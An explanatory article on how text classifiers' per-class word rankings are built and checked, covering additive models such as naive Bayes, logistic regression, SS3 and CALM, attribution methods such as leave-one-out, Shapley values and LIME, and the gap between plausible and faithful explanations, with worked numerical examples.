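# Explaining Text Classifiers by Ranking Words for Each Class: How It Is Done, How to Check It, and What It Shows About Reasoning

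## What a ranked list of words says about a classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters are a familiar example, and statistical offices also use text classifiers on a large scale. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics converts employers' written accounts of workplace injuries into standard codes for details such as occupation, kind of injury and body part. People assigned all of these codes before the 2014 survey, but by the 2021–22 surveys a program assigned about 92 percent of them, according to BLS's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*. The French statistical office, Insee, uses a model to sort descriptions of businesses into roughly 750 activity codes for the national register, and human coders handle cases where the model's confidence is low, according to Tayebjee's *torchTextClassifiers*.

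People who run a text classifier, or are affected by its decisions, often want to know why a text got its class. A common answer is a ranked list, for each class, of the words that counted most toward it, usually with a number beside each word or a colour behind it. In *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning* (2026), for instance, a classifier identifies reports of software problems that point to weaknesses in a program's overall structure. For one such report, the words that counted toward this class include "decoupled", "refactor" and "should move".

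A list like that is easy to read, and easy to read too much into.

### From a message to a class

Suppose a company has a program that sorts customer messages into Billing, Technical and Sales. A customer writes, "The app crashed after you charged me twice. Please refund the invoice." The program picks Billing. It lists "refund", "charged" and "invoice" under Billing, "crashed" and "app" under Technical, and no notable words under Sales.

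To get there, the program first cuts the message into tokens, the units of text that a classifier reads. A token can be a word, a piece of a word or a short phrase. AIML4OS's *Supervised approach using TorchTextClassifiers*, a tutorial on coding business activities, cuts "I sell croissants" into "i", "sell", "croi" and "##ssants", where the double hash marks a piece that continues the word before it. (Someone then has to add the scores of the pieces back together before showing a list of words to anybody.)

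A neural classifier next replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a token or a whole text inside the model. Training adjusts these numbers so that tokens with similar uses get similar embeddings. "Refund" and "reimbursement" would probably have similar embeddings, which helps the classifier handle a message that contains only the rarer word.

Out of all this the classifier computes a class score for each class, a plain number that the literature also calls a logit. Say the message gets 3 for Billing, 1 for Technical and 0 for Sales. A step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that for class k with score z_k:

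$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here that gives 84.4 percent for Billing, 11.4 percent for Technical and 4.2 percent for Sales. These probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, so a word's effect on one class's score has to be compared with its effect on the others. If "please" added 2 to all three scores, the probabilities would not change, but "please" would be at the top of a Billing list based on the Billing score alone.

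Some classifiers compute a class score by adding up one number for each token. The number shown beside a word is then that token's contribution to the score, such as 1.4 for "refund". A neural network that mixes its tokens together has no such numbers, so a separate method has to calculate a score for each token afterwards, called an attribution. Contributions and attributions look the same on a screen. For the surveys of 2014–17, BLS's program used logistic regression, which adds up weights for words, pairs of words and other features. It has used neural networks since 2018.

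### Five claims in one list

Take "refund" at the top of the Billing list. A reader might conclude any of the following, and each conclusion needs its own evidence.

- Association: "refund" goes with Billing in the training data. A count of the word in each class of the labelled messages would settle this, without any model.
- Arithmetic: "refund" adds 1.4 to the Billing score. The evidence is the model's own weights, provided the score really is a sum of separate terms.
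- Removal: without "refund" the output would change. The evidence is a second run of the model on the message with the word deleted or replaced.
- Reasoning: the model went from "refund" to Billing by a sensible rule, such as "a person who asks for money back has a billing matter". Evidence would be the model's behaviour on new messages where this rule and cruder ones give different answers, or a look at the steps inside the model.
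- Correctness: Billing is the right class. The evidence is the judgement of someone who knows where such messages belong.

It is tempting to treat these as one claim in five strengths, but they come apart in both directions.

A word can matter to the model without being associated with any class. Suppose every message sent through the company's website, whichever desk it is for, ends with the automatic line "Manage invoices online", so that "online" appears equally often in all three classes. A good classifier can still use the word, because an "invoices" that comes with "online" is probably just the footer, and "online" can cancel the push that "invoices" gives toward Billing. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, looked for this gap between association and importance in image classifiers. They trained models to tell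 cats from dogs on three sets of pictures: one with a faint watermark on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, one with the watermark on half of each, and one with no watermarks. Five attribution methods gave the watermarked area raised importance under all three kinds of training. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45 percent of the variation in that importance, while the watermark's association with a class in training explained at most 3 percent. Clark and colleagues attribute this mainly to the watermark's sharp edges and brightness, which words do not have, so the size of the effect may not carry over to text, but a high rank still doesn't establish that a word is typical of the class.

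In a classifier that adds up word scores, deleting a word removes exactly that word's contribution from the class score. Deleting "refund", which contributes 1.4, lowers the Billing score from 3 to 1.6 and the probability of Billing from 84 to 57 percent, but the message still goes to Billing. If "charged", which contributes 0.9, is also deleted, Technical wins by 47 percent to 35. Removing "refund" alone therefore changes the output if "output" means the probability, but not if it means the label, so anyone explaining the classifier has to specify which they mean.

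The link is looser with attributions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish an attribution, which divides a prediction among the features, from a causal effect, which is the change in the prediction when someone intervenes on a feature. Most attribution methods divide the prediction relative to a reference input, and the result depends on which reference is used. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that a ranking means little unless those assumptions are stated. The AIML4OS tutorial similarly warns users to treat word scores as a way to explore the model's behaviour, "not as proof of causality".

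Even a clean removal result doesn't identify the rule a classifier follows. One program might send every message containing "refund" to Billing, while another might identify who is requesting what. Removing "refund" from the customer's message could lower the probability by the same amount in both. The two programs would classify "I don't want a refund, I want the app to work" differently, but a reader can't tell from the list for the original message which program is running.

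The list also doesn't show whether the classifier's answer is correct. If the company treated double charges after a crash as a software fault and wanted them sent to the Technical desk, the list would be the same. A high probability doesn't show that the answer is correct either, and a reported "confidence" may be a worse guide than it looks. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) audited seven models that return a probability for each permitted answer and produce no text. The software that ran them also reported a confidence, which it calculated from those probabilities with a fixed formula. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, one version of the software gives a confidence of 0.632 and a later version gives 0.844, and neither figure is the chance that the answer is right.

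### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. "Refund, charged, invoice" is a plausible list for Billing regardless of how the model chose that class, while "the, me, after" is implausible but could be entirely faithful to a bad model.

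Jacovi and Goldberg think the mix-up is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but does not match what the program did, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, raise the same worry about classifiers for human-rights judgments, where a reasonable-looking list of words can hide biased or arbitrary patterns.

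Usefulness does not show that an explanation is accurate, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though every highlight was wrong about what the model relied on.

In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network to pick out the words that annotators had marked as justifying a label, using the attention weights of the language model BERT (numbers that govern how much each token draws on each other token). On hate-speech posts, its choices matched the human markings with an F1 score of 0.473 (a combined measure of misses and false alarms), against 0.396 for the best of thirteen other methods. Mihaila argues that when the stakes are high, agreement with people is a more principled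 test than deleting words, because deletion produces unnatural text and a model may have other routes to the same answer. Both problems with deletion are real, but they don't make human markings evidence about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude such markings from any test of faithfulness because they reflect what the model should do. A check matters most when a classifier has learned to rely on cues it shouldn't use, and a ranker trained to choose words that people approve of could be least reliable in that case.

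The definition of faithfulness depends on the phrase "reasoning process", but Jacovi and Goldberg find no standard answer to what that means for a model. For a text classifier, a workable definition is the steps the model computes to get from the text to the label, together with the rule that determines the label across many texts, including untested ones. A word list gives something more like the inputs to this process, without the steps or the rule.

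A ranked list also assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent of each other. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption. They do not endorse it, but they report that researchers rely on it. The phrase "not a refund" violates the assumption because the joint effect of "not" and "refund" differs from the sum of their separate effects. Such a joint effect is called an interaction, and a list with one number per word cannot represent it.

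Six years later, checking faithfulness is still an open problem. Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use stand-in tests, which can disagree from one task or model to the next. Jacovi and Goldberg advised asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than whether it is simply faithful or not.

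### A system that codes accident reports

Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich (2026), in *AISA*, built a system in which most of these claims appear together. It assigns codes to written reports of workplace accidents, using the same US classification as BLS. An existing language model turns each report into one embedding of 768 numbers. Six small neural networks use that embedding to predict, respectively, the event, the source of the injury, its nature, the part of the body, whether there was a hospital stay, and whether there was an amputation. On 15,439 test reports, the event network chose the right one of 49 codes 75 percent of the time. The source network, which has 79 codes, was right 69 percent of the time, and the right code was among its top three 88 percent of the time.

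To show which words counted, the system deletes each word in turn, computes the embedding again and records how far the probability of the chosen code falls. If k is the code that the network chose for report x, the score of word w is

$$p_k(x) - p_k(x \text{ without } w)$$

A positive score means that the word supported the code, and a negative one that it pulled the other way.

Smetana and colleagues show the result for one accident involving an asphalt pulverizer. The words that contributed to the prediction included "machine" and "struck" for the event code; "natural gas line" and "explosion" for the source code; "third-degree" and "burns" for the nature of the injury; and "face", "arm" and "hand" for the body part. Because the phrases were fitting and largely different across the four networks, they conclude that the predictions reflect "genuine reading of the narrative rather than a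 shared lexical shortcut".

The scores support the removal claim for this report and count against the idea that all four networks rely on the same few words. But the example is weak evidence of "genuine reading", which is a claim about reasoning, because a lookup table that maps "burns" to burns and "hand" to a body part would produce much the same highlights. The event code is another reason for doubt. It was "Roadway incidents involving motorized land vehicle", but the highlighted words suggest that a machine hit a gas line and caused an explosion. If that is what happened, "struck" may have been the kind of surface cue that the example is meant to rule out.

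The example also cannot show whether the prediction was correct, because it comes from a second database whose records have no official codes in this scheme. One of the three researchers coded 100 reports from that database, all of fatal accidents, before seeing any output. The networks' predictions matched those codes in 54 percent of cases for the event and 69 percent for the body part. The researcher found no amputations in the 100 reports, but the amputation network, which was 99 percent accurate on the original test reports, predicted one in 39 of them. Deleting words one at a time would still have produced a ranked list for each of those 39 predictions.

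## Building a classifier whose word scores add up to its decision

Smetana and colleagues had to delete words one at a time because no part of a report's embedding corresponds to "struck" or "burns". An additive classifier makes this unnecessary because its class score is a sum of terms that each depend on one token or one piece of the input. A word list built from those terms matches the model's arithmetic by construction, but someone still has to choose which numbers to put in it, and the obvious choice is often a bad one.

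### Naive Bayes and logistic regression

Naive Bayes gets its numbers by counting how often each word occurs in the labelled texts of each class. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class c given a text is proportional to the share of texts in that class, P(c), times the probability that the class would produce those words. The "naive" part is the assumption that, within a class, words occur independently of each other, which makes the second factor a product of one probability per word. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

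$$\log P(c \mid \text{text}) = \log P(c) + \sum_w n_w \log P(w \mid c) + \text{constant}$$

Here n_w is the number of times word w occurs in the text, and the constant is the same for every class. The contribution of w to class c is n_w log P(w|c). (Software usually adds a small count, often one, to every word in every class, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.)

These contributions are all negative, and the commonest words have the least negative ones. Suppose "the" makes up 5 percent of the words in Billing messages and 4.8 percent in Technical ones, while "refund" makes up 0.4 percent and 0.04 percent. The natural logarithms for Billing are −3.00 for "the" and −5.52 for "refund", so a Billing list sorted by log-probability has "the" far above "refund". Subtracting the Technical values reverses the order, to 0.04 for "the" and 2.30 for "refund". The difference is a log-probability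 ratio,

$$n_w \log \frac{P(w \mid A)}{P(w \mid B)}$$

and it measures how strongly the word favours class A over class B. "Refund" is ten times likelier in Billing, and the logarithm of ten is 2.30.

Logistic regression learns its weights instead of reading them off from counts. The score of class k is

$$z_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\, x_j$$

where x_j is the value of feature j in the text, w_kj is that feature's weight for class k, and b_k is a bias term that applies to every text. The feature value can be a word count, a 1 or 0 for present or absent, or a count scaled down for words that occur in many texts. The contribution of feature j is its value times its weight.

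Logistic regression adjusts all its weights together during training. If "credit" and "card" nearly always occur together, naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice, while logistic regression can divide it between the two words. The footer word "online" from the earlier example has a log-probability ratio of about zero in naive Bayes, but logistic regression can give it a negative weight for Billing. So unlike a naive Bayes ratio, a logistic regression weight is evidence only of how the model computes its score, not of how the word is associated with the class in the training data.

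The display should also include the bias term. ELI5 is a software library that displays model weights, and its tutorial *Debugging scikit-learn text classification pipeline* trains logistic regression to sort messages from four online discussion groups. For a message about kidney stones, the words add 8.958 to the score for the medicine group and the bias subtracts 5.013, which leaves 3.945. For the atheism group, the words add 1.743 but the bias subtracts 10.453. Someone who saw only the highlighted words would think the message leaned slightly toward atheism.

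### Why a ranking should compare classes

Take a message with three words that count, "please", "refund" and "invoice", and a classifier with no bias terms.

| Word | Billing | Technical | Sales | Billing minus Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| please | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| refund | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| invoice | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Score | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Softmax gives Billing a probability of about 0.90, Sales 0.05 and Technical 0.04. "Please" tops the Billing list but, as before, has no effect on the answer. Subtracting 2.5 from all three of its weights gives scores of 3.5, 0.5 and 0.7 and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

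The last column doesn't have this problem. Its entries show why the classifier chose Billing rather than Sales, and they add up to Billing's lead of 2.8. They can also be converted directly into odds. The word "refund" multiplies the odds of Billing against Sales by e^1.9, or about 6.7, and "invoice" multiplies them by about 2.5.

To score words for a class without choosing a particular rival, one can subtract each word's average weight over all the classes from its weight for that class. For Billing, this gives "refund" 1.23 and "invoice" 0.70, with "please" again at zero. The Sales list changes more. By raw weight, all three words support Sales, with "please" first. After subtraction, none of them does, with "invoice" at −0.20 and "refund" at −0.67. But "invoice" still favours Sales over Technical by 0.3, which the average can hide, so a display should state which comparison it uses.

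The cancellation of "please" depends on softmax. Some software instead trains a separate yes-or-no model for each class, converts each score to a probability separately, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The kidney-stone figures fit this method, because ELI5 shows 0.989 for medicine, whereas softmax would give 0.9998. With this method, Billing in the example would get 0.34 with the original weights and 0.43 after the subtraction. Billing would have the highest probability in both cases, so "please" would change the reported probability but not the label.

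Ranking words by their probability within each class, without comparing classes, can put the same words at the top for more than one class. In *AI for Regulatory Affairs*, Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2025) classified descriptions of medical devices from a Chinese regulator's database into three risk classes, from Class I (low) to Class III (high). For naive Bayes, they list the ten words with the highest log-probability in each class and describe higher-scoring words as "more closely tied to the class". Five words, "product", "needle", "consists", "used" and "tube", are in the top ten for both Class II and Class III.

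Subtracting one column from the other shows that three words on the Class III list favour Class II over Class III. "Tube" has a log-probability of −6.07 in Class II and −6.49 in Class III, so it is about 1.5 times likelier in Class II. "Consists" and "used" are also likelier in Class II. "Product" and "needle" do favour Class III, but only by factors of about 1.3 and 1.25. The list still has some use, since "product" is at least nine times likelier in Class III than in Class I, but a reader has to do the subtraction to find that out.

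A second problem with that list is that it comes from a different model than the reported accuracy. Han and colleagues report an accuracy of 52 percent for a naive Bayes model that uses embeddings, while the listed words come from a naive Bayes model that uses weighted word counts.

### SS3, which compares classes inside each word's value

The SS3 classifier makes the comparison while it computes a word's value. Burdisso, Errecalde and Montes-y-Gómez (2019), in *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection*, designed it to look for signs of depression in social media posts, where a system has to read posts as they arrive and justify a decision about a person. They note that naive Bayes is a special case of their framework but explains decisions poorly, because very frequent words overshadow the useful ones.

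Training only fills one dictionary per class with word counts. From these, SS3 computes a "global value" between 0 and 1 for each word w and class c, as a product of three factors:

$$gv(w,c) = lv(w,c) \cdot sg(w,c) \cdot sn(w,c)$$

Suppose the most frequent word in each of the three help-desk classes occurs 400 times, and "refund" occurs 36 times in Billing, once in Technical and 4 times in Sales.

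The local value, lv, divides the word's count by the count of the most frequent word in the class and raises the result to a power σ:

$$lv(w,c) = \left(\frac{tf_{w,c}}{\max tf_c}\right)^{\sigma}$$

Burdisso and colleagues suggest a σ of around 0.5, which amounts to taking a square root and narrows the gap between common and rare words. "Refund" then has local values of 0.30 in Billing, 0.05 in Technical and 0.10 in Sales. "The" would be close to 1 in all three classes.

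The significance factor, sg, is close to 1 if the word's local value in this class is well above its median over all classes, and close to 0 if it is not:

$$sg(w,c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\left(4\,\frac{lv(w,c) - \text{median}}{\lambda \cdot \text{MAD}} - 2\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between the local values and their median. For "refund", the median is 0.10 and the distances are 0.20, 0.05 and 0, so the MAD is 0.05. With λ set to 1, significance is 1.00 for Billing, 0.02 for Sales and practically 0 for Technical.

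The sanction factor, sn, lowers the value of a word that is significant for several classes. If S is the sum of the word's significance in all the other classes and there are K classes,

$$sn(w,c) = \left(1 - \frac{S}{K-1}\right)^{\rho}$$

With ρ at 1, "refund" has a factor of 0.99 and a global value of about 0.30 in Billing. Its global value in the other two classes is almost zero.

Burdisso and colleagues give similar illustrations. "The" has a local value of 0.92 but a significance of only 0.05, so its global value is under 0.05. "Bread" keeps 94 percent of its local value for food, but "apple" keeps only about half of its local value for technology because it is also significant for another class.

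A program with only two classes needs a different measure from the significance formula. Its two local values are always equally far from their median, and that distance is also the MAD, so the fraction in the formula is 1/λ for the higher value, however small the gap between them. With λ at 1, "the" would get a significance of 0.98 in whichever class used it slightly more.

To classify a text, SS3 splits it into paragraphs, sentences and words. It looks up each word's value for every class, then combines the values by sentence, by paragraph and finally for the whole text. In an example from Burdisso and colleagues, a sentence about an Apple web browser scores 3.45 for technology and 0.1 for business. A second sentence, about a company's decision to withdraw the browser, scores 0.2 for technology and 1.9 for business. The totals are 3.65 for technology and 2.0 for business.

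PySS3, a software version of the method, uses addition at every level by default, according to its documentation page *The SS3 Classification Model*, so each occurrence of a word adds the word's global value to the final score. PySS3 also allows other operations, such as taking the maximum, but then only the highest-scoring word in a sentence counts and the word scores no longer add up to the final score. Addition also makes a decision easy to update, because the program only has to add the values of each new post. In one case Burdisso and colleagues describe, the running total for depression passed the total for no depression at a user's 66th post.

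Global values are never negative, so no word can count directly against a class. A high value also does not always help choose between classes. For example, if "apple" has 0.80 for technology and 0.75 for food, it would rank high on a list of technology words but give very little reason to prefer technology to food. SS3 removes words like "please", but a comparison between the leading classes is still worth showing.

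Classifiers usually handle an interaction such as "not good" by giving the phrase its own score. *t-SS3* (2019) extends SS3 this way, learning to recognise useful word sequences while it reads a stream of posts.

### One text or a whole class

A list for one text gives the contribution of each word in that text. A list for a class should show what the classifier relies on across many texts, and it is less clear how to make one, even when every contribution is exact. Sorting by weight is simple but favours rare words. If "chargeback" has a weight of 3 and occurs once in a thousand messages, its average contribution is 0.003. If "invoice" has a weight of 0.9 and occurs once in every three messages, its average contribution is 0.3. Sorting by weight would put "chargeback" at the top of the list, even though "invoice" contributes 100 times as much on average.

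In *Class Explanations*, Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023) classified Swedish parliamentary speeches as coming from the Moderates or the Social Democrats, and listed the most important words for each party. For logistic regression, they could take the words with the largest weights. BERT has no such weights, so they took the ten words with the largest attributions from each correctly classified speech and pooled them by party. In one version, they dropped words found in only one or two speeches, then ranked the rest by total attribution divided by number of occurrences.

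The resulting Moderate list starts with the Swedish words for "left-wing government", "poverty alleviation" and "benefits dependency", and ends with "as" and two forms of "one". The list is easy to read, but dividing by occurrences pushes down common words even if, together, they decide many speeches. The logistic regression model did give predictive weight to small words, including the Swedish for "also" and "in particular". Two people who tried the task on 100 speeches were right 58 and 56 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for logistic regression and 78 percent for BERT on the test set. Saynova and colleagues suggest that the people looked for clues about policy, while the models also picked up habits of speech. A class list with policy words at the top could therefore leave out much of what made the models more accurate than the people.

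One word, "budgetpropositionen" (the budget bill), came out as important for both parties. Saynova and colleagues think the parties use it in different contexts. This could not happen in a two-class logistic regression on single words, because each word has one weight, whose sign assigns it to one party. BERT can use the same word as evidence for different parties in different speeches, which a pooled list cannot show.

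Class lists are good for finding shortcuts, which are surface cues that predict the label in the training data but aren't what the task is about. In the ELI5 tutorial, the top word for the medicine group is "pitt" (weight 2.016), ahead of "doctor" (1.951). "Rutgers" ranks above "church" for the Christianity group, and "mathew" and "keith" rank above "atheism" for the atheism group. These shortcuts are names and pieces of email addresses. An explanation of a single message would reveal them only if that message contained them.

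When the tutorial's classifier was retrained without message headers and footers, its accuracy fell from 0.891 to 0.852. ELI5 describes this as progress because the first figure was probably inflated by email addresses that wouldn't help classify messages from other people. The words in the kidney-stone message now added 1.747 to the medicine score instead of 8.958, and some of the highest-weighted words were common ones like "do" and "my". Removing such words raised accuracy to 0.871. The word scores added up exactly to the classifier's score at every stage, even when the classifier was relying on email addresses.

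### Keeping the sum with a language model

When logistic regression is trained on a language model's embeddings, the class score is an exact sum over embedding dimensions, not words, so any word scores are attributions rather than terms in that sum. Buckmann and Hill (2025), in *Improving text classification*, trained logistic regression on embeddings of 4,096 numbers from a small language model, Llama 2 7B. With 100 labelled examples per task, the classifier's accuracy averaged 0.80 over 17 tasks, compared with 0.77 for the much larger GPT-4, which had no examples.

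CALM, short for Classification with Additive Large Language Models, keeps the sum by moving it up a level. K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025), in *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text*, built it for documents that divide into parts, such as the sections of a hospital admission note or the answers on a form. The same language model reads each part separately, and a small output layer for that part turns the result into one number per class. If ℓ_i holds these numbers for part i of M parts, the class scores are

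$$z = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell_i + b$$

Each ℓ_i depends only on part i, so it is exactly that part's contribution to the sum. When predicting whether a patient will die, K and colleagues report each part's score for death minus its score for survival, which already compares the two classes. To rank the parts overall, they average the absolute value of this difference across all patients.

The language model can still use interactions within a part, so it can handle "no fever" correctly if both words are in the same part. But this means the individual words in that part have no exact contributions. CALM can't capture interactions between parts. K and colleagues give the example of a lab value that looks normal on its own but is worrying at the patient's age, where the age is in a different part of the record.

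They tried to recover some of this with a version called CALM², which adds a term for every pair of parts. A note with 8 sections gets 28 extra terms and a form with 50 questions gets 1,225, which is a lot to show anyone. CALM² scored higher than CALM in only 10 of 20 combinations of language model and settings, and never with one of the five language models, so the results are more mixed than K and colleagues' conclusion that CALM² outperforms CALM. Training CALM to imitate an ordinary language-model classifier worked better, improving scores in 14 of 15 combinations without adding any terms.

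Exact contributions also made some faults easy to find. CALM gave different risks to "Room air" and "Room air (RA)", which mean the same thing. K and colleagues warn that a drug may contribute heavily to predicted death only because doctors give it to very sick patients.

### The cost in accuracy

How much accuracy an additive classifier gives up depends on the task and on how much work goes into it. Wahde, Della Vedova and colleagues (2023), in *An interpretable method for automated classification of spoken transcripts and written text*, took more trouble than usual. Their task was to tell sentences from radio transcripts apart from sentences in Wikipedia, with 13.6 million sentences in all. The classifier adds up weights for about 4.5 million single words and word pairs. Each weight starts from a comparison of the two classes,

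$$w_i = \frac{c_1(i) - c_0(i)}{c_1(i) + c_0(i)}$$

where c_1(i) and c_0(i) are the counts of feature i in written and spoken sentences, and training then adjusts it.

This classifier labeled 95.3 percent of test sentences correctly, compared with 97.3 percent for DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. Ordinary logistic regression reached 92.2 percent and naive Bayes 89.8 percent. Word pairs accounted for one percentage point of the classifier's accuracy. It made about 1.7 times as many mistakes as DistilBERT, but it trained in minutes on a desktop computer, while DistilBERT took about 60 hours on different hardware.

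Wahde and colleagues' display, which uses colours for words and brackets for pairs, represents the calculation exactly, but it does not show exactly what deleting a word would do. A word's contribution equals the effect of deleting it only in a plain sum over single words. In this classifier, deleting a word also breaks up the pairs it belongs to and creates a new pair. The classifier also divides its sum by the number of features in the sentence, so every other contribution changes a little.

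Suvanto (2025), in *Enhancing glass-box methods for part-of-speech tagging and text classification*, applied the same kind of classifier to film reviews. Its accuracy rose from 89.5 to 92.5 percent after Suvanto merged in weights learned from 25 million reviews on another website. The best neural classifier in the comparison reached 96.5 percent, with fewer than half as many errors as the merged classifier. Some of the weights looked odd. Before the merger, "great" had a weight of 1.49 and "terrible" had −2.24, so together they would have pushed a review toward negative.

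| Source | Task | Measure | Additive | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wahde and colleagues | Spoken or written sentence | Accuracy | 0.953 | 0.973 |
| Suvanto | Positive or negative film review | Accuracy | 0.925 | 0.965 (best of several) |
| Saynova and colleagues | Party of a speaker | Accuracy | 0.769 | 0.784 |
| K and colleagues | Death in hospital, from 8 sections | AUC-PR | 0.496 | 0.532 |
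| K and colleagues | Death in hospital, from 50 answers | AUC-PR | 0.451 | 0.467 |

The hospital rows are for one language model, Qwen3-8B. AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is higher when a model ranks the patients who died above those who survived. A random order would score about 0.10 on the hospital-death task. Averaged over all seven language models, CALM scored 0.03 lower than the ordinary classifier with sections and 0.02 lower with answers. On a third task, predicting death within 30 days of discharge, CALM scored slightly higher than the ordinary classifier with each of the four language models K and colleagues tried.

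In 2019, Burdisso and colleagues reported that SS3 outperformed the 30 entries in a 2017 competition on early detection of depression, some of which used neural networks. Those networks were much weaker than current language models, so the result is only weak evidence of how SS3 compares with models today.

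## Scoring words in a classifier that does not add them up

People who choose a neural classifier for its extra accuracy lose the exact word contributions and have to rely on attributions instead. Most attribution methods measure how the score changes when words are missing, or how it would change if the input shifted slightly. Because the methods make different comparisons, they can disagree about whether a word counted for or against the class, even in a text of two words.

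### Leaving one word out

The simplest method, which Smetana and colleagues used on accident reports, deletes each word in turn. The attribution of word i is f(x) − f(x without i), where f(x) is the class score. This method needs only the classifier's outputs, and a text of n words takes n + 1 runs. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out another advantage, which is that two networks that always produce the same outputs get the same attributions, even if they work differently inside.

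Interactions cause trouble. Suppose a classifier scores how favourable a review is, and gives these scores to four versions of a very short one:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 |
| good | +2 |
| not | −0.5 |
| not good | −2 |

Deleting "not" from "not good" raises the score from −2 to +2, so "not" gets −4. Deleting "good" raises it from −2 to −0.5, so "good" gets −1.5. The two attributions add up to −5.5, although the whole text scores only 2 below the empty one. The words have a joint effect of −3.5, which is the score of −2 minus the +1.5 that their separate scores add up to. Each deletion removes all of this joint effect, so leaving out one word at a time counts it twice.

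Deleting one word at a time can also miss an effect. Suppose a message contains both "refund" and "reimbursement", and the Billing score is 3 with either or both of them and 0 with neither. Deleting either word alone doesn't change the score, so both get an importance score of 0, and a reader would conclude that neither mattered. Long texts often contain repeated evidence like this.

### Shapley values

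Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. To apply them to a text, we add its words one at a time, starting from none, and record how much each word changes the score. A word's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order.

The words in "not good" can be added in two orders. If "not" is added first, it changes the score by −0.5 and "good" then changes it by −1.5. If "good" is added first, it changes the score by +2 and "not" then changes it by −4. The averages are −2.25 for "not" and +0.25 for "good".

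So leaving one out counts "good" against a favourable score, while the Shapley value counts it slightly in favour. Both calculations are correct. The first measures what "good" does in this text, next to "not", and the second averages that with what "good" does on its own. Removing "good" would raise the score by 1.5, although a Shapley value of +0.25 might suggest that the score would fall.

Whichever of the two synonyms comes first adds 3 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 1.5, which is more useful than giving both zero.

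With more words, it is easier to group the orders by which words are already present. If N is the set of all n words and v(S) is the score when only the words in S are present,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several attribution methods together under the name SHAP. They show that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties:

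- Local accuracy: the attributions, plus the score of the reference input, add up to the score of the text.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the text gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a word adds at least as much as before in every context, its attribution does not fall.

The guarantee requires running the classifier on every subset of the words in a text. A text of 20 words has 2^20 subsets, or just over a million, so in practice software samples them.

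The guarantee also leaves open what v(S) means, since a classifier can't take a text with gaps as input. For sentiment classification, *The Explanation Game* (2019) suggests an empty string as the reference input. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average score over inputs that share the known features, but this is hard to estimate, so they approximate it by filling the gaps without regard to those features. Sarpong and Commey note that the definition and the approximation agree in general only when features are independent, which words are not. If "credit" is missing from "my credit card", filling the gap based on the other words might give "debit", while ignoring them might give "Tuesday".

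The reference matters even for logistic regression. If the features are independent and the reference is the average text, Lundberg and Lee's formula scores a feature by multiplying its weight by the difference between its value and its average value. If "invoice" has a weight of 0.9 and appears in a third of messages, it scores 0.6 in a message that contains it and −0.3 in one that does not. Under the earlier definition, its contributions would be 0.9 and 0.

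### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple additive model to the classifier's behaviour around one text and shows the simple model's weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier they could query.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the standard software does. For a text with d distinct words, it picks a random number s from 1 to d, picks s words at random, and deletes every occurrence of them. It does this 5,000 times by default and records the classifier's probability for the class each time. Each distorted text then gets a weight that depends only on how many words are missing:

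$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The setting ν, called the bandwidth, is 0.25 by default. A version that has lost half its distinct words gets a weight of about 0.50, and one that has lost 90 percent gets about 0.02. Finally, a weighted linear regression predicts the recorded probabilities from which words are present:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{m} \pi_m \Bigl(f(x_m) - \beta_0 - \sum_{j} \beta_j z_{mj}\Bigr)^2$$

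Here z_mj is 1 if word j is still in version m and 0 if not. The coefficient β_j is the attribution of word j. The software also adds a small penalty on large coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues limit the list to a fixed number of words and repeat the procedure separately for each class.

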